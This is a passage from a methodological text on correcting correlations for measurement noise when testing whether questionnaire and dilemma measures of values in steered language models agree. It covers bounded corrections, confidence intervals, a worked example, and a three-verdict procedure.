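4. If both pass, calculate an upper 90% confidence bound for each reliability and divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds. Cut the result back to 1 or −1 if necessary.

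If the ratio is 2.0 for both instruments, the estimated reliability of each three-form average is 0.50 and its upper bound is 0.64. The ordinary correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.60, while Li and Ni's would raise it to 0.47. Dividing by the upper bound usually makes the correction too small, but it avoids extreme results. With 50 targets and three forms, Li and Ni's method can multiply a correlation by at most 2.12.

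If the correlation is based on a different number of forms than the reliabilities, the method converts the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the noise is much larger at one end of the score range, the method also calculates a bound by resampling the targets and uses the larger of the two bounds.

The method reduces error more in larger studies. With 500 simulated units and a reliability of 0.2, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units, it made no correction in 87% of runs, so the error hardly changed. With 50 units and a reliability of 0.5, which is closer to that of many instruments in this field, the error fell only from 0.060 to 0.055. At this size, the method mainly prevents absurd results. It can also be too conservative. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the reliability 0.2, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that uses simulation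 to choose a minimum reliability.

The limit on the result holds for any data, but the confidence bounds assume that true values and noise are normally distributed and that every target has the same amount of noise. In simulations where the noise varied strongly with the score, the 90% bounds were high enough only 79–84% of the time. The method also assumes that the two instruments have independent errors and that no form shifts every target's score. If a form does, the method corrects too much, because its one-way formula counts the shift as noise. Subtracting each form's average beforehand removes the shift but makes the test only approximate.

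### Intervals for the true correlation

Li and Ni's method returns one number without an interval. Moss provides intervals that account for uncertainty in the reliabilities. Each interval contains every true correlation compatible with some plausible combination of the observed correlation and the two reliabilities.

In one of Moss's examples, 488 sixth-graders took two questionnaires about how they see themselves. The scores correlated at 0.57, and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03. Moss's 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1, so the questionnaires may measure the same thing, but the true correlation could also be noticeably below 1.

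An older, widely used interval treats the reliabilities as known exactly. In Moss's simulations, with 50 to 400 people, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 82% of the time on average, and they did worst in samples under 200. Moss's intervals contained it 97–99% of the time, slightly more than intended, but they can be too wide to be informative. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the interval runs from −0.16 to nearly 1.

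Another approach is to estimate the reliabilities by splitting the data and to find the interval by bootstrap, repeating the calculation on samples drawn from the data with replacement. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a study of how well one model can explain a concept to another. They correlated their measure of success with the accuracy of a model that labelled texts for the same concept. The two measures used different documents, so an odd document could not raise both.

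The correlation between two halves of a dataset estimates the reliability of only one half, so the researcher has to use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full dataset before correcting a correlation based on it. Spangher and colleagues found that they had made this adjustment for only three of their six tasks, and they now report results both with and without it. For creative writing, the corrected correlation was 0.61 with the adjustment and 0.78 without it. For peer review, the corrected correlation without the adjustment was above 1 in 42% of the bootstrap samples.

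*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies the internal components of unsteered models, also divides full-data correlations by half-data reliabilities, so it treats the result as a diagnostic rather than an estimate of the true correlation. Its rule for deciding when to interpret a correlation is still useful. It calls an effect reliable if the two halves of the data correlate at 0.6 or more, attenuated from 0.3 to 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. A low correlation with an unresolvable effect is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

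### Correcting only one side

Some researchers correct for noise in human data but not in model data. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) steered models with 272 Taiwanese students' answers to one questionnaire and had the models predict the students' answers to six others. The larger models exaggerated the relations between questionnaires, so traits that were moderately correlated in the students were more strongly correlated in the predictions.

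The models' correlations may be stronger than the human ones because the models leave out the random noise in human answers, which weakens correlations. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) argues for this explanation after finding a similar exaggeration. If noise explains the whole difference, correcting the human correlations for it should remove the difference. Hsu and colleagues measured the difference as a slope, where 1 means that the predicted correlations are as strong as the human ones. After they corrected the human correlations, the average slope for models with at least seven billion parameters was still 1.26.

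That conclusion depends on which reliabilities Hsu and colleagues used. When they repeated the correction with 16 narrower scales, the average slope was 0.79, which would mean that the models understate the relations. When they kept only the five scales with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80, it was 1.30. Several of the narrower scales have only two items and alphas between 0.30 and 0.60, which they think underestimate the scales' reliability. If two such scales correlate at 0.20 in people, alphas of 0.30 would correct this to 0.67, but true reliabilities of 0.60 would correct it to only 0.33. Their explanation is plausible, though dropping 11 scales also changed which traits they were comparing.

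Hsu and colleagues did not correct the model's scores because they saw no equivalent of human measurement error in them. A steered model's scores contain noise if other wordings would have worked equally well. In this study, such noise would have weakened the predicted correlations, so it can't explain why they were too strong. When a questionnaire is compared with dilemmas, both sets of scores come from the model, so both need correcting.

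A one-sided limit is appropriate when one side has no noise. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared model predictions with survey results. On one ranking of questions related to ideology, two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.35, but a trained model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. The model's correlation could exceed 0.35 because its predictions had no sampling noise. The limit for such a prediction is √0.35, or 0.59.

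Regression needs a different correction. Suppose a steered character gives a beggar one more coin for each standard deviation of benevolence, and a researcher estimates this effect using benevolence scores with a reliability of 0.60. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that if the researcher rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, noise multiplies the estimate by the square root of the reliability, which here gives 0.77 coins. The usual correction divides this estimate by the reliability and gives 1.29 coins, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

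### An invented example with sixty targets

As an invented example, suppose a researcher steers a model toward 60 targets and measures tradition once with a questionnaire and once with dilemmas. Reliability across forms and contexts is 0.60 for the questionnaire and 0.50 for the dilemmas, and their scores correlate at 0.36.

The ceiling is √(0.60 × 0.50), or 0.55, and the corrected correlation is 0.36 / 0.55, or 0.66. With 60 targets, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.56. Because this interval includes the ceiling, noise alone could explain the apparent partial disagreement between the instruments. A true correlation as low as 0.21 could also explain it.

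The researcher then gives each instrument in four forms and averages the scores. This raises the reliabilities to 0.86 and 0.80 and the ceiling to 0.83. The observed correlation should rise to about 0.83 if the instruments agree perfectly, but only to about 0.54 if the true correlation is 0.66. The table assumes the second result.

| | One form of each instrument | Average of four forms |
|---|---|---|
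| Ceiling | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Observed correlation | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 95% interval for the observed correlation | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Moss's 95% interval for the true correlation | 0.01 to 1 | 0.28 to 0.93 |

The corrected correlation is the same in both columns, but only the second column is evidence of real disagreement. Its interval for the observed correlation excludes the ceiling of 0.83, and Moss's more cautious interval excludes a true correlation of 1. (Li and Ni's method would return about 0.62 for the four-form averages.)

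The ceiling is uncertain too. With 60 targets and four forms, the 95% intervals for the two reliabilities are about 0.79 to 0.91 and 0.70 to 0.87. If both reliabilities are at the bottom of their intervals, the ceiling is 0.74, still above 0.70. If the true correlation were 0.66, a study this size would pass this stricter test about three quarters of the time.

Detecting smaller disagreements requires more targets. If the true correlation were 0.90, the observed correlation would be about 0.75, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.84, and the researcher could not rule out perfect agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that disagreement, the researcher would need about 165 targets with four forms each, even if the reliabilities were known exactly.

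### How the wrong reliability changes the result

Suppose the researcher had estimated reliability by repeating one wording in one context and got 0.95 for the questionnaire and 0.90 for the dilemmas. With one form of each instrument, the ceiling would appear to be 0.92 and the corrected correlation 0.39. The interval of 0.12 to 0.56 would be far below the ceiling, and the researcher would report a real disagreement that might only be sensitivity to wording.

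Internal consistency can mislead in the same way, because it can reflect a fixed habit of answering. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 instruction-tuned models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree with statements describing a trait usually disagree with statements describing its opposite, so human scores on the two kinds of statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, because a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. Such biases accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people.

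Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 for questionnaires whose items all pointed the same way, but near zero or negative for those that balanced items pointing in opposite directions. The higher values would imply a high ceiling on agreement between instruments, although much of what the questionnaire reliably measures is a readiness to agree. If the dilemmas don't elicit that readiness, the two instruments will disagree for reasons that have little to do with values. On the PVQ, centring removes a general readiness to agree, so a researcher should also calculate reliability from centred scores.

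Errors that the instruments share cause the opposite mistake by making agreement look too high. If the same conversation came before both instruments in the example and their errors correlated at 0.3, about 0.13 of the observed 0.36 would come from shared error. The corrected correlation would then be 0.41 instead of 0.66.

If one judge rates both instruments, its particular way of scoring can also affect both sets of scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts on several qualities. Their scores correlated at 0.52 on average, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for specificity, with integrity at 0.32. Much of a score therefore depends on which model is judging.

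Reanalysing the same answers provides even less independent evidence. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) gave models an income and measured how much they would pay for a public policy. Different statistical methods applied to the same answers supported the same conclusions, but the paper calls this a weak test. Asking the question in another format produced less agreement. Even within the open-ended format, letting GPT-4o reason before answering multiplied the amount it would pay by 2.3.

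### A procedure with three verdicts

These problems suggest an order of work. The example continues with 60 targets, four forms and a ceiling of 0.83.

1. State the claim and decide which conditions count as error before collecting any data. Also choose the lowest true correlation that will count as agreement, such as 0.80.
2. Give each instrument in several forms. Put the two instruments in separate sessions, after different conversations, and use different judges if they need judging.
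3. Check the direction and range of the scores. Hung found reversed direction labels in one instrument before using it, and such a mistake would have looked like strong disagreement. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, persona prompts pushed 48% of the self-reports of openness to the top of the scale, where targets can no longer differ.
4. Estimate the reliability of the scores that will enter the correlation, with the same number of forms. If either reliability is not clearly above zero, stop and report the result as undecided.
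5. Calculate the ceiling, the observed correlation and its 95% interval. If the whole interval is above the ceiling, look for shared error or an underestimated reliability.
6. Compare the interval with the ceiling and with the lowest correlation that counts as agreement. In the example, the latter is 0.80 × 0.83, or 0.66.

The verdict is *agreement as high as noise allows* if the interval includes the ceiling and lies entirely above 0.66. It is *real disagreement* if the interval lies entirely below the ceiling, and *undecided* otherwise. Agreement requires the 0.66 bound because a very small study would have such a wide interval that it would nearly always include the ceiling. To allow for uncertainty in the reliabilities, the researcher should require the interval to lie below 0.74 for real disagreement and above 0.71 for agreement.

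A researcher who tests all ten of Schwartz's values needs wider intervals. Even if the instruments agreed perfectly on every value, ten tests would produce at least one false finding of disagreement about 22% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Using 99.5% intervals lowers this to about 2%.

With the first verdict, the researcher can say that the steering produced differences in tradition that appear in nearly the same order on both instruments. Either instrument can then be used to rank these targets, as long as it has enough forms. The verdict doesn't show that the steering reached its goal, because both instruments could rank the targets alike but wrongly, for example if the steering prompt contained a mistake. It also doesn't show whether the scores are at the intended level. To check both, the researcher has to compare the scores with the intended profile. The reliability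 of a verdict of agreement also depends on the precautions taken against shared error.

A finding of real disagreement is less vulnerable to positively correlated errors, because they would have made the instruments agree more. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found real disagreement between unsteered models. It measured which exam questions each of eight models answered differently after irrelevant text was added, and found almost no correlation between the models. The measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise couldn't explain the result.

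With this verdict, the researcher can say that steering affected professed tradition and choices about tradition differently, so each instrument needs its own result. The steering may still have worked, since the tradition target may score highest on both instruments. The disagreement may also be small if the interval is narrow. For example, an interval of 0.70 to 0.73 would imply a true correlation of about 0.85 to 0.88.

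An undecided result does not show whether the instruments agree, although each may still show that steering raised the average score. Even a very low correlation can be undecided. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.09 between unsteered models' self-reports and human ratings of their behaviour. For a single trait, 25 models would give an interval of about −0.32 to 0.47 around that figure, which excludes strong agreement if the ceiling is 0.7, but not if it is 0.45. The researcher should report the interval and the ceiling, then add forms if the ceiling is low or targets if the interval is wide.

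If two instruments still disagree after correcting for noise, that doesn't show which one is right. The correlation between them is symmetric, and reliability shows only that a score is repeatable. A questionnaire that measures a tendency to agree can be more reliable than dilemmas that measure real priorities. Both instruments can also be right about different things, since a person can sincerely value tradition and still take a job abroad. A multitrait-multimethod test can show whether each instrument separates tradition from other values, but not which one predicts what the model will do in use.

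That requires a third measure, chosen to suit the purpose of the steering. If the model will advise users, the researcher can collect its advice in realistic conversations, score it with a new judge, and see which instrument better predicts the scores after correcting for noise. The measure has to be independent of both instruments. Advice about the same dilemmas, for example, would favour the dilemma instrument because the two would share details. Even a clear result would show only which instrument better predicts advice, and a developer who wants to simulate survey respondents might reasonably choose the other.
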